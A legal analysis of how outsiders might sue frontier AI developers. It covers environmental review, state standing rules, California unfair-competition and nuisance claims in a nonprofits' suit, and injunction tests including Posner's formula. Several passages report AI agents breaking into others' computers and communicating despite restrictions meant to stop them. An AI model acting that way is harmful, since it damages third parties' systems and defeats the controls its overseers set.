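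A mandatory federal licence would give plaintiffs their best chance, because granting it would be a final decision under the government's control. The developer would cite *Seven County* to argue that any damage would come from the separate acts of criminals who misused the model. The plaintiffs could answer that the railway board in that case had no authority over oil refineries, whereas an agency that licensed models for safety would exist to prevent such misuse. They might win an order for a better environmental study, though a judge would probably defer to any reasonable one. Congress would probably also require a safety assessment in the licensing law, which would be far more useful than an environmental assessment.

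An ordinary government contract gives outsiders weak grounds for a challenge. When the Pentagon buys access to a model already on general sale, the purchase does not cause the release. Outsiders also cannot easily use contract law, because only actual or prospective bidders can protest a federal contract award. Federal funding to develop a new model would be a better target, and a programme run by the government itself would resemble the breeder reactor programme. One possible example is the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to build AI systems for scientific research. Plaintiffs would still have to identify a concrete proposal and a physical effect.

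Testing a model in a secure facility for 30 days has little effect on the environment unless something escapes. After the break-in at Hugging Face, a plaintiff could plausibly argue that an agency should consider that possibility before running dangerous agents on its own computers. Secrecy would be an obstacle, though. In *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981), the Supreme Court held that the Navy did not have to publish an impact statement on storing nuclear weapons near Pearl Harbor, because it could neither admit nor deny that it planned to store them. The Court said the Navy's compliance with NEPA was "beyond judicial scrutiny". The benchmark for frontier models is also classified, so an agency might be able to keep both the test and its study of the risks out of court.

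A data centre is more likely than a model to trigger NEPA review because it uses land, water and electricity. A developer that builds on federal land will usually need a federal decision that NEPA covers. Federal funding has been a less certain trigger since July 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to presume that financial help for less than half of a data centre's cost does not bring it under NEPA. A developer can avoid both triggers by building on private land with private money. If a court ordered a study, it would concern power lines and cooling water, so the agency could complete it without examining what the model can do.

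## Suing in state court under consumer and nuisance law

An outsider with no government decision to challenge has to sue the developer itself. Federal judges have dismissed such suits under Article III, which does not bind state courts. In *ASARCO v. Kadish* (1989), Arizona taxpayers and a teachers' association challenged the state's terms for mineral leases. The U.S. Supreme Court thought they would have lacked standing to sue in federal court, but accepted that the Arizona courts could hear the case, even though it raised a question of federal law.

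### How far the states differ

Some states, such as Texas, closely follow the federal test for standing. In others, a statute that lets someone sue can be enough to establish it. *Committee to Elect Dan Forest v. Employees Political Action Committee* (2021) concerned a television advertisement that allegedly did not fully disclose who was behind it. The candidate whose committee sued had won the election, so the advertisement apparently had not harmed him. The North Carolina Supreme Court let the case proceed because the legislature had created the right to sue and the state constitution does not require an injury in fact. If North Carolina let any resident sue over a missing AI risk report, its courts could hear cases that federal courts would have to dismiss under *TransUnion*.

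Michigan's Environmental Protection Act of 1970 lets "any person" sue to protect air, water and other natural resources, even from conduct that is only likely to damage them. If a pollution standard applies, the judge can find it inadequate and order a better one. The Michigan Supreme Court imposed the federal standing test on these suits in 2007, in a dispute over Nestlé's pumping of spring water, but abandoned that test for Michigan's courts in *Lansing Schools Education Association v. Lansing Board of Education* (2010). The Act does not cover what a model can do, though it might help someone who objects to a data centre's use of water.

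Many states also let taxpayers sue over unlawful public spending. In *Weatherford v. City of San Rafael* (2017), the California Supreme Court held that a plaintiff need not own taxed property to bring such a suit. A resident could use one to challenge a city's unlawful purchase of an AI system, but not a purchase that was merely unwise. Winning the suit would not stop the developer from selling the system to other buyers.

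Tamlyn Hunt might have done better in state court. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed his nuisance claim against OpenAI for lack of federal standing, without deciding whether releasing an AI system can be a nuisance. Hawaii's own courts have looser standing rules. In *Akau v. Olohana Corporation* (1982), a beach access case, the Hawaii Supreme Court held that a member of the public can sue over a public nuisance even if everyone else suffers the same kind of injury. Hunt would still have needed to show a real injury, and his list of things that AI "could" do might not have been enough.

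### California's Unfair Competition Law

The Unfair Competition Law (UCL) lets a judge ban unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, including those a company only proposes to adopt. A private plaintiff can get an injunction or recover money the defendant took, but not damages.

A practice is "unlawful" if it breaks almost any other law, even one that private people cannot sue to enforce. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), the California Supreme Court let a company that had not been injured sue a grocery chain for selling cigarettes to children, although only prosecutors could enforce the underlying criminal law.

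Some lawyers abused this freedom by threatening car repair shops and restaurants with lawsuits over technical violations and demanding settlements. In November 2004 voters approved Proposition 64, which limits private UCL suits to people who have suffered an injury in fact and lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. The loss can be small. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), shoppers could sue because a false "Made in U.S.A." label had led them to buy locks they would not otherwise have bought.

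Plaintiffs can still base UCL claims on violations of other laws after Proposition 64. They might therefore use the UCL to sue over violations of SB 53, California's frontier AI statute, which gives them no cause of action and reserves its civil penalties for the attorney general. For example, a hospital that had to pay for its own tests because a developer withheld a required report could seek an injunction under the UCL. The developer would reply that the legislature meant to leave all enforcement to the attorney general.

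The UCL is stricter than federal law about when an association can sue. The California Supreme Court held in *Amalgamated Transit Union v. Superior Court* (2009) that an association cannot bring a UCL claim based on its members' losses. A nonprofit must therefore show that it lost money or property itself, or find a member who did and is willing to sue.

### *Irreplaceable Education Fund v. Anthropic*

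Four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the UCL in San Francisco Superior Court on 12 November 2026. Irreplaceable Education Fund is the lead plaintiff. The others are Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online; The Alliance for Secure AI; and Public Citizen, the consumer group that lost the tyre case in the D.C. Circuit. Their lawyers include Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, and a lawyer from the legal nonprofit that had already sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in.

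Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems
- trying to build AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence
- deploying advanced systems that could cause a catastrophe
- deploying systems that break into other people's computers
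- deploying systems that their developers might be unable to contain

The plaintiffs also argue that these practices create a public nuisance. According to Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, the complaint relies on both the "unlawful" and "unfair" parts of the UCL.

Hacking is the easiest of the five practices to fit into existing law, since California already criminalises knowing, unauthorised access to a computer. No California statute forbids the development of superintelligence, so the plaintiffs need nuisance law or the vaguer idea of unfairness for that part of their case. California's appeal courts disagree about what makes a practice unfair to consumers. Some weigh its harm against its usefulness, while others require a link to a policy the legislature has already adopted. Under the first approach, a judge might have to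 weigh new medicines against the risk of a pandemic.

The plaintiffs want two orders, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). The first would bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best one they had when the complaint was filed. The second would bar them from using AI systems to conduct or direct research into more capable systems without human direction. Both orders would cover internal work as well as public releases.

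As of 13 November, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling and no response from any defendant. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to answer a complaint after receiving it, so the first responses may not be due until mid-December. Claims Journal reports that Meta declined to comment.

### Staff time as a loss of money

The plaintiffs claim they had to divert resources from other planned work to respond to the dangers of the companies' models, according to ABC News. Their best precedent is *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023). The insurer Aetna allegedly threatened doctors in its network who referred patients to doctors outside it. The association, which represents doctors, spent 200 to 250 hours of staff time investigating the policy and advising its members. The California Supreme Court held unanimously that this use of staff time could count as a loss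 of money or property.

Under *Aetna*, an organisation can sue if a business practice threatens its genuine, existing mission and the organisation spends resources to counter the threat. Money spent on the lawsuit does not count. A nonprofit that learns of a dangerous release should therefore do its work to counter the threat before it hires lawyers, and keep records of the guidance it writes and the projects it postpones.

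Public Citizen has protected consumers since 1971, so its mission clearly predates the dispute. The Alliance for Secure AI may find it harder to show that it diverted resources, because warning people about AI is its ordinary work. The case can continue if any one of the four plaintiffs has standing.

The companies' best argument on this point is that *Aetna* no longer reflects what voters wanted from Proposition 64. The measure's stated purpose was to stop suits by people without an injury "under the standing requirements of the United States Constitution". A year after *Aetna*, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* that a group cannot satisfy those requirements by spending money to oppose a policy.

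The nonprofits can answer that voters adopted the federal rules as they stood in 2004, when federal courts in California accepted diverted resources as an injury. The San Francisco judge has to follow *Aetna* regardless, so the companies would probably need the California Supreme Court to reverse its position.

### Whether a nuisance can lie in the future

California law defines a nuisance to include anything injurious to health, or any obstruction to the free use of property that interferes with people's comfortable enjoyment of life. A nuisance is public if it affects a considerable number of people at once. The nonprofits' allegations follow this wording closely. *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* (Dino, 2026) describes alleged risks to public health and computer systems.

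Agents that break into databases arguably interfere with property already, but a catastrophe caused by a future model would be only a threatened nuisance. In *Koll-Irvine Center Property Owners Association v. County of Orange* (1994), businesses near John Wayne Airport sued over fuel tanks that they believed might explode. A California appeal court upheld the dismissal of their case and held that fear of a future injury did not amount to a nuisance.

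Courts sometimes stop a nuisance before it causes harm. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), a company had buried toxic waste above an abandoned coal mine in Illinois, with the state's permission. Experts testified that the ground would sink and let chemicals escape. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close the site and dig up the waste, because it was highly probable that the site would cause injury. Justice Howard Ryan, who agreed with the result, thought the court should accept a lower probability when the possible harm is severe.

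Ryan's view would help the nonprofits a great deal, but a California judge does not have to follow it, and the Illinois experts could study the mine and predict how the ground would move. The nonprofits rely heavily on warnings by company leaders, including Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world". Such remarks are good evidence that the companies knew of a danger, but an offhand prediction from eleven years ago does little to establish how likely that danger is.

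Hetzscholdt identifies another gap in the plaintiffs' argument, which tends to treat the companies' incomplete understanding of their models as an inability to control them. Nobody can predict everything about an aircraft or a drug either, but regulators allow both because people can test them and limit the risks. The plaintiffs can reply that the agents in the Hugging Face attack found ways to communicate with one another despite restrictions meant to prevent it. That is strong evidence that one set of controls failed, but it does not show that adequate controls are impossible.

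### The special-injury rule

Under California's Civil Code, a private person can sue over a public nuisance only if it is "specially injurious" to that person. The injury must differ in kind from everyone else's. If a fallen tree blocks a public road, for example, a driver who has to take a detour normally cannot sue. The businesses near the airport also failed this test, because other people in the area faced the same danger of an explosion.

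A risk to all of humanity fits this rule badly, which may be why the nonprofits sued under the UCL. They can argue that they are enforcing the UCL's ban on unlawful practices, and that Proposition 64 sets the standing rule for such a claim. The California Supreme Court has often let UCL plaintiffs enforce laws they could not have enforced directly.

The companies can answer that the Civil Code lets private parties sue over a nuisance that specially injures them "but not otherwise". California courts do not let plaintiffs use the UCL to get around an absolute bar in another law, so the outcome may depend on whether a judge reads "but not otherwise" as a bar on all private enforcement or only as a limit on ordinary nuisance suits. If the plaintiffs lose that argument, they could still argue that their diverted staff time is an injury different in kind from the danger everyone faces.

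Government lawyers do not have this problem. California's attorney general sued OpenAI four days after the nonprofits filed their suit and also seeks abatement, the traditional remedy for a public nuisance. The state's case is narrower but easier to prove because it concerns one company and an attack that has already happened.

### Causation across five developers

Suing several developers weakens the objection that a rival would release a similar model anyway, but the nonprofits must then connect each company to the harm. Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs open their complaint with five incidents, all involving agents from OpenAI or Anthropic. Google, Meta and SpaceX can argue that their own systems did nothing in those incidents that forced a nonprofit to spend money.

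California's lead paint litigation offers the plaintiffs some help. In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017), ten cities and counties sued paint makers over lead in old houses. The appeal court upheld the liability of three companies for promoting lead paint for indoor use despite knowing it was dangerous. The local governments had to show that each company's promotion was a substantial factor in creating the nuisance, but they did not have to trace the paint in each house to a particular maker. The companies' knowledge was essential to their liability, so executives' warnings about AI could matter more under nuisance law than they do for federal standing.

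The plaintiffs could argue that each developer likewise contributes to a shared danger by racing the others. According to EconoTimes, they claim that competition pushes the companies toward more capable systems. However, when the governments sued over lead paint, it was already on the walls of houses, and doctors knew how it poisoned children. The plaintiffs in the AI case have no comparable injury to trace to Google or Meta.

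*In re Firearm Cases* (2005) is a better precedent for AI companies. Several California cities and counties claimed that gun makers and distributors supplied dealers in ways that helped criminals get guns. The appeal court rejected their UCL and nuisance claims because they had not shown that these practices caused any particular criminal to get a gun. Plaintiffs suing an AI developer would face the same problem if the catastrophe they feared required a criminal to misuse a model. The problem is less serious if they fear that an AI agent will attack other computers without instructions, because the developer's own system would do the damage.

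### Whether a judge should set policy for an industry

In *Diamond v. General Motors* (1971), a Los Angeles resident sued nearly 300 companies and public bodies over smog, on behalf of more than seven million people. The appeal court agreed that the air was badly polluted but dismissed the case because the plaintiff wanted a judge to impose stricter limits than elected officials had adopted. The nonprofits face the same objection because they want a judge to freeze a technology when neither Congress nor the California legislature has done so.

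More recently, in *State ex rel. Hunter v. Johnson & Johnson* (2021), the Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment over the marketing of opioid painkillers. It held that nuisance law does not cover the sale of lawful products and that judges should not use it to make policy. The ruling does not bind California courts, which reached the opposite result in the lead paint case, but its reasoning would appeal to a cautious judge.

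The companies can add that politicians are already working on the problem. California has adopted SB 53, and Democrats who want to regulate AI have just won control of Congress, according to ABC News. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord on 29 September that calls for outside safety checks. California judges can also decline a UCL claim that would make them do a regulator's work, as an appeal court did in *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), a case about nursing home staffing levels.

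The nonprofits have reasonable answers to much of this. California had a health department to supervise nursing homes, but no state agency can forbid the release of a frontier model. The White House accord has no sanctions or mandatory timetable. A UCL claim does fail if another statute clearly permits the practice or bars the suit, but SB 53 requires disclosure and does not clearly permit dangerous releases. The legislature also wrote the UCL broadly so that judges could deal with new forms of misconduct.

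A judge may accept these answers and keep the case, but they do not justify the orders the plaintiffs want. The judge would have to define "more capable" without an agreed measure, and a new model might be better at diagnosing disease but worse at hacking. The judge would then have to supervise research at five companies, possibly for years. The nonprofits have stronger legal arguments for an order to isolate agents during tests and report any escapes, which would be much closer to the proven incidents.

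### Removal to federal court

A defendant usually has 30 days after receiving the complaint to remove the case, meaning move it to federal court, and it must show that the federal court could have heard the case from the start. Diversity jurisdiction will probably not help the AI companies here. Four of the five developers have their headquarters in California, and a defendant sued and properly served in its home state cannot remove a case on that ground.

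The companies could argue that the complaint raises a federal question. A federal judge rejected a similar argument after OpenAI removed Florida's case to federal court, and the nonprofits' UCL claim also comes from state law.

Companies that carry out work under federal officials' direction have a separate right to move some cases connected with that work from state to federal court. Developers with military contracts could invoke it, as oil companies did when cities sued them over climate change. The oil companies mostly failed to keep the cases in federal court, but they delayed them considerably. Baltimore sued in Maryland's courts in July 2018, and the dispute over which court should hear the case lasted until April 2023. A delay that long would make an advance challenge pointless.

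A defendant that removes a case to federal court may still end up back in state court, because the federal court has to return the case if the plaintiff lacks Article III standing. In *Collier v. SP Plus* (2018), customers sued a car park operator in state court for printing too much card information on receipts. The operator removed the case and then argued that the customers had no Article III standing. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed that the complaint did not show standing and ordered the case back to state court.

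A party that wants to stay in federal court has to prove that the court has jurisdiction. OpenAI persuaded the judge in Hawaii that Hunt's fears were speculative. If it removed the nonprofits' case to federal court, it would have to argue that they face a concrete injury that a court order could remedy. The companies will probably prefer to attack the case in state court in San Francisco. If they lose there on a federal defence such as free speech, they can eventually ask the U.S. Supreme Court to review the judgment, even though the nonprofits might not have been able to start the case in federal court. The Supreme Court allowed this in *ASARCO* because the judgment itself had injured the losing side.

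### A lawsuit against slowing down

Customers sued AI developers eight weeks before the nonprofits did. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini filed the suit in a federal court in California on 18 September, hoping to represent subscribers nationwide. They argue that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow AI progress, which would make subscriptions less valuable.

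The subscribers allege that most of the coordination took place on 12 September. Dario Amodei published an essay that day urging the industry to slow down together, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, publicly supported his proposals. The subscribers will have to prove that the companies made an agreement and did not just express similar opinions. Amodei acknowledged the legal risk in his essay and suggested that the government could mediate the talks or "at least enable" them.

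The subscribers have an easier route to federal standing than Hunt did. They pay for a product and say the defendants' conduct made it worth less, which is an ordinary economic injury. Antitrust law also lets private people seek an injunction against "threatened loss or damage", so they do not need a cause of action from another field of law. They would still have to show that an agreement had made their subscriptions worse or was about to.

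The plaintiffs do not object to a company deciding on its own to slow down. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also accept the companies' right to ask Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation. This is a small concession, since antitrust law generally lets rivals lobby the government together.

The antitrust suit could make it harder to settle the San Francisco case. If the developers settled by jointly promising the nonprofits to slow down, the subscribers could cite that promise as further evidence of an illegal agreement. A developer that wanted to settle would be safer making a separate promise about only its own models. If a judge instead ordered all five developers to stop, each could say it was obeying a court and had made no agreement with its rivals.

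## Winning an injunction before harm occurs

An outsider with standing and a legal claim still needs a judge to act before the model causes harm. Courts have long issued injunctions against wrongs that have not happened yet, but they demand strong evidence and compare the feared harm with the harm the order would cause.

### Restraining a feared wrong

English judges developed the *quia timet* injunction, from the Latin for "because he fears", for people who could show that someone was about to injure them. In *Fletcher v. Bealey* (1885), a paper maker who used water from the River Irwell sued a company that was piling up chemical waste upstream. The judge required proof that the danger was imminent and that the damage would be very substantial. He refused the injunction because the company might still keep the waste out of the river, but he left the paper maker free to sue again if the danger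 grew. Waiting to see whether the danger grows is sensible for a waste heap, which neighbours can watch, but it works badly when a developer is about to publish a model's weights, because published weights cannot be recalled.

American courts disagree about how certain a future nuisance, known as an anticipatory nuisance, must be before they will stop it. Wisconsin courts act only if a nuisance will "necessarily result", according to *Appeals Court Addresses Anticipated Nuisance Claim in Frac Sand Case*, a note by the law firm Axley. The Illinois Supreme Court applied a lower standard in 1981, when it closed the Wilsonville chemical dump because serious harm was "highly probable".

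The company had state permits to build and run the dump, and 185 more for individual deliveries. The trial lasted 104 days, and the experts disagreed about almost everything. The company's engineers expected the ground above the old mine to sink only slightly. Nolan Augenbaugh, who chaired a university mining department, dug a trench across cracks in a nearby wheat field and poured green dye into another crack ten feet away. The dye reached the trench within 25 minutes. After the dump opened, the company's own experts also found that the soil was at least nine times as permeable as the state's suggested limit.

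Another witness feared an explosion but could not write out the chemical reaction that would cause it. The court accepted his evidence because he could name the chemicals in the trenches and there were signs that they would mix. It gave the permits no weight because the state had relied on company data that proved wrong at trial. A court could likewise give no weight to a government clearance for an AI system if officials had relied mostly on the developer's own tests.

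*Wilsonville* is an imperfect precedent for AI. The dump was already giving off dust and smells, so the court found an existing nuisance whose worst damage was still to come. Continuing break-ins by AI agents might also count as an existing nuisance, but a model that has done nothing yet would not. The villagers also waited 16 months for the trial court's judgment, and the appeals took almost three more years.

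*Re-Validating The Doctrine of Anticipatory Nuisance* (Smith, 2005) argues, as Justice Ryan did in *Wilsonville*, that judges should weigh both the probability and the magnitude of an injury. The federal test for a preliminary injunction gives judges less room to do this.

### The four-factor test

In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), environmental groups had won limits on the Navy's use of sonar in training off Southern California, because the noise can injure whales. The U.S. Supreme Court lifted the limits that the Navy disputed. It held that a plaintiff must show four things:

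- it is likely to win the case
- it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order
- the balance of hardships favours it
- the order would serve the public interest

The lower courts had accepted a "possibility" of irreparable harm because the groups' legal claim was strong. The Supreme Court called that standard "too lenient". It also held that the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed the groups' interests. A developer that supplies the military would rely heavily on that part of the ruling.

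Harm is irreparable if a payment after trial could not make up for it. Deaths qualify, and so can purely financial losses if the defendant could not pay for them. A catastrophe whose damages exceeded what the developer and its insurers could pay would therefore meet this part of the test. The requirement in *Winter* that irreparable harm be likely is a much bigger obstacle. A judge who follows *Winter* could accept that a deployment has a 5% chance of causing a disaster and still refuse the injunction.

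Some courts apply the test more flexibly. In *Alliance for Wild Rockies v. Cottrell* (2011), a dispute over logging after a forest fire, the Ninth Circuit held that "serious questions" about the merits can suffice if the balance of hardships tips sharply towards the plaintiff. Pacific Legal Foundation's *Lower courts make rare remedies run-of-the-mill in environmental litigation* argues that one trial judge then also relaxed the requirement of likely harm, which *Winter* does not allow.

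California's state courts weigh two factors, the plaintiff's chance of winning and the harm each side would suffer before trial. A strong showing on one makes up for a weaker showing on the other, although the California Supreme Court held in *Butt v. State of California* (1992) that the plaintiff must have at least some possibility of winning. Both flexible versions still refer to harm the plaintiff is likely to suffer, so they help a challenger with an untested legal theory more than one who fears an improbable catastrophe.

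Judges must also consider whether a narrower remedy would be enough. In *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), the federal government had approved genetically engineered alfalfa without an environmental impact statement. The trial judge cancelled the approval, banned almost all planting and stopped officials from allowing even limited planting in the meantime. The Supreme Court overturned both bans by seven votes to one. Cancelling the approval had already made planting unlawful, and officials might have allowed some planting far enough from the plaintiffs' fields to protect them. A frontier model has no such approval to cancel, so an outsider would need an injunction. But a judge who thought better-isolated tests would protect the plaintiff would have good reason not to ban the model.

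Even proof that a company is breaking a statute does not guarantee an injunction. In *The Incoherent Law of Environmental Injunctions*, Boudreaux (2025) criticises the Supreme Court for making the remedy "hit-or-miss" in environmental cases. But Congress can take away a judge's discretion to refuse an injunction. In *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978), the Court stopped a nearly finished dam to save a small fish because it read the Endangered Species Act as leaving no room to balance costs.

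### Posner's formula

In a contract dispute over surgical staplers, Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, reduced the decision to a comparison of two possible mistakes. A judge can wrongly refuse an injunction to a plaintiff who later wins, or wrongly grant one to a plaintiff who later loses. The judge should grant it if

P × H(plaintiff) > (1 − P) × H(defendant)

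P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial, and each H is the irreparable harm one side would suffer if the court mistakenly ruled against it. Harm to third parties counts too, so a nonprofit could include the danger to the public, and a developer could include the harm to patients who would wait longer for a useful model.

Suppose a nonprofit has a 10% chance of winning, and a delay would cost the developer an unrecoverable $200 million. The right-hand side is 0.9 × $200 million, or $180 million. The left-hand side is a tenth of the expected harm, so the expected harm must exceed $1.8 billion. If the feared catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, its probability must be above 0.18%, or about 1 in 556.

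These figures are only illustrative, and the result changes a great deal with the assumptions. In the table, the catastrophe always costs $1 trillion.

| Chance of winning | Cost of delay | Share of the risk that the order removes | Probability of catastrophe needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $200 million | All | 1 in 556 |
| 50% | $200 million | All | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1% | $200 million | All | 1 in 51 |
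| 10% | $2 billion | All | 1 in 56 |
| 10% | $200 million | One tenth | 1 in 56 |
| 10% | $2 billion | One tenth | 18% |

The third column matters because rivals may carry on, or the developer may release the same model unchanged when the order ends. A delay prevents harm only if someone uses the time to find and fix the danger.

P is the chance of winning under the law, not the chance of a catastrophe. If no law forbids the release, P is zero and even the largest catastrophe would not justify an injunction. A better legal claim can therefore help a challenger as much as better evidence of danger. In the example, raising P from 10% to 50% cuts the required probability of catastrophe to one-ninth of what it was.

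Posner wrote that the formula was "not offered as a new legal standard" and that judges usually cannot quantify these factors. Judge Luther Swygert dissented, arguing that a mathematical formula does not suit a remedy that depends on flexible judgement. Under *Winter*, the nonprofit in the first row would lose anyway, since neither its victory nor the catastrophe is likely. Posner's own court, the Seventh Circuit, has since become stricter too. In *Illinois Republican Party v. Pritzker* (2020), it required a strong showing on the merits, so a 10% chance would not be enough there either.

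### The security bond

A federal plaintiff who wins a preliminary injunction normally has to post security to compensate the defendant if the order turns out to be wrong. The distributor in the stapler case posted $5 million. The bond caps what the defendant can recover, so the plaintiff knows the most it could lose.

In Posner's formula, a bond reduces the defendant's irreparable harm. If the nonprofit could post $150 million, only $50 million of the developer's loss would remain uncovered, and the required probability would fall from 1 in 556 to about 1 in 2,222. Few nonprofits could raise that much. Federal judges have often let environmental groups post a token sum, but they might hesitate when the order could cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars. California's rules also require security in most cases but exempt the state, which is another reason to prefer an attorney general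 as the plaintiff.

### Which order to ask for

A wider order does more harm to the defendant and is harder for a judge to supervise. The table roughly compares four possible orders.

| Order | Chance of getting it before trial | How a judge could check compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Halt all development of more capable models | Very low | Inspect research inside the company and decide what counts as more capable |
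| Delay one release until testers finish specified tests | Low, but better with evidence of a particular flaw | Check that the testers have filed their report |
| Appoint an outside monitor | Low before trial, higher in a settlement or after a win | Read the monitor's reports |
| Suspend one dangerous user's account | Fairly high with evidence of a threat | Check the account, and look for new ones |

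The four nonprofits in San Francisco want the broadest kind of order. Florida's request for outside approval of OpenAI's safeguards is closer to a delay for testing, but it would need a named tester and a clear list of tests. If the order lasted "until the model is safe," the judge would have to decide the whole scientific dispute. Having it expire once a laboratory has finished ten specified tests would give it a definite end, though it would not stop a release if the results were bad.

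*Designing Technology Remedies* (Chapman, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reviews nearly 100 remedies from technology, public health and civil rights cases. It recommends an independent monitor with the power to audit the company, and warns that staff training alone may achieve little. There is a precedent in Microsoft's antitrust case, where the 2002 judgment set up a committee of three experts with access to the company's source code. But that judgment followed a trial and a settlement, and many of the remedies in the review were also settlements. Settlements are better evidence of what a defendant will agree to than of what a judge will order in the first weeks of a case.

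A monitor also does much of the work of supervising an injunction, usually at the defendant's expense. This helps answer the court's warning in *Walgreen v. Sara Creek*, a dispute over a shopping centre lease, that many injunctions require "continuing supervision by the court, and that is costly".

*Doe v. OpenAI* shows that a narrow order is much easier to win. Doe relied on California's sliding scale and argued that suspending one account would not harm OpenAI, while leaving it open might lead to her death. In Posner's terms, the order would do the defendant almost no harm, so even a modest chance of winning would justify it. For the same reason, she asked the judge not to require a bond.

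The judge kept the account locked and ordered OpenAI to give Doe's lawyers the man's chat logs by 17 April, Bloomberg Government reported. The logs may have been more valuable than the lock, because OpenAI had them and Doe needed them to judge the threat. A nonprofit could likewise ask for a developer's safety tests before its injunction hearing. There is no public report of what the judge decided at the next hearing, on 6 May.

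Two trademark cases follow the same pattern. A federal judge stopped OpenAI from using the name "cameo" for features of its video generator, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Blocked From Using ‘Cameo’ Name in Sora Trademark Lawsuit* (2026). In April another judge extended the earlier temporary ban on the name "io" until the end of the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Barred From Using ‘io’ Name for Devices in Trademark Suit* (2026). Anyone can see whether a company is using a name, and the company can still sell the product under another one.

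### Disputed science and the timing of the request

The developer will produce experts who call the danger speculative. *Wilsonville* suggests that a challenger can overcome such disagreement with measurements from the site itself, especially the defendant's own. The AI equivalent would be a test in which the model in question escaped its controls, or an internal report that the developer had ignored. General surveys of expert opinion about AI would be much less useful. A judge deciding on a preliminary injunction has to rely mostly on written statements and a short hearing, rather than the 104 days of testimony in *Wilsonville*.

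The developer will add that delay causes harm too. A model that finds software flaws may help defenders fix them, and one that speeds up drug research may save lives. These benefits belong in the public interest part of the test. They are a good argument against a long halt but a weaker one against a three-week delay, unless the developer can identify people who need the model in those weeks.

Timing also matters, because the harm looks remote if the challenger sues before the developer has announced a release, and the judge may conclude that there is no emergency if the challenger waits too long. xAI waited too long when it challenged a Minnesota law against apps that create fake nude images. It asked for an emergency order nearly three months after the governor had signed the law and three days before it took effect. The judge refused because the delay suggested that the harm was "not immediate",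 according to Techdirt's *preliminary injunction* page.

A well-prepared plaintiff can get a quick decision. Anthropic sued the US government on 9 March 2026 after officials labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and it won a preliminary injunction 17 days later, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). But Anthropic had a strong free speech claim, and the government's action was already hurting its business. A nonprofit with 60 days would probably need to file within the first two weeks, with its experts' statements ready.

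### The political question defence

The court in Hawaii did not decide OpenAI's argument that AI policy belongs to Congress and the president. Under *Baker v. Carr* (1962), a federal court should decline a case if, among other things, the Constitution gives the issue to another branch or there is no workable legal standard for deciding it. A request to make AI "safe" could fail for lack of a standard, but a request to stop a company's AI agents from entering other people's computers would not, because judges already apply laws against hacking.

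Climate lawsuits are the closest comparison. In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), several states and other plaintiffs asked a federal court to limit power companies' emissions as a public nuisance. The Supreme Court split four to four on whether the courts could hear the case, which left in place an appeals court ruling that rejected the political question defence. All eight justices rejected the federal nuisance claim because Congress had given the EPA the job of regulating emissions. They did not decide what happens to claims under state law. Congress has not given any agency a similar power over frontier models. If it passed the FRONTIER Act, developers would have a better argument that Congress had displaced any federal nuisance claim.

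### Whether a ban on release restrains speech

A prior restraint is an official order that forbids speech before it takes place, and American courts presume these orders unconstitutional. They have occasionally allowed one in order to prevent a catastrophe. In 1979 a federal judge barred *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. He compared the harm of wrongly barring publication with the harm of wrongly allowing it, much as Posner did later, and feared that wrongly allowing it might lead to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all". The government dropped the case six months later, after others had published similar information.

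It is unclear whether releasing a model counts as speech. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. They rely partly on *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, a case about encryption software, in which the Ninth Circuit distinguished code that people read from code that only instructs a machine. That decision does not bind other courts. Mark and Scher expect judges to allow a licensing system for releases even if models are speech. A ban on publishing AI research would be much harder to defend, since the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. An injunction should therefore leave the company's researchers free to publish papers.

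Defendants have had less success with free speech arguments lately. Chapman and colleagues report that more claims against chatbot companies now survive early attempts to dismiss them. In one of the first, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a Florida federal judge declined at that stage to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. OpenAI has raised a free speech defence in a suit over the mass shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. But these plaintiffs want damages for past harm, and a judge may protect speech more strongly when someone asks for a ban.

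An injunction may also affect users' rights. In Doe's case, OpenAI argued that cutting a person off from ChatGPT for every purpose was too broad, citing *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that kept convicted sex offenders off social media. The Volokh Conspiracy describes the concern as serious because a court order raises a constitutional issue that OpenAI's own decision to ban a customer would not. An order delaying a new model would not cut anyone off from tools they already use.

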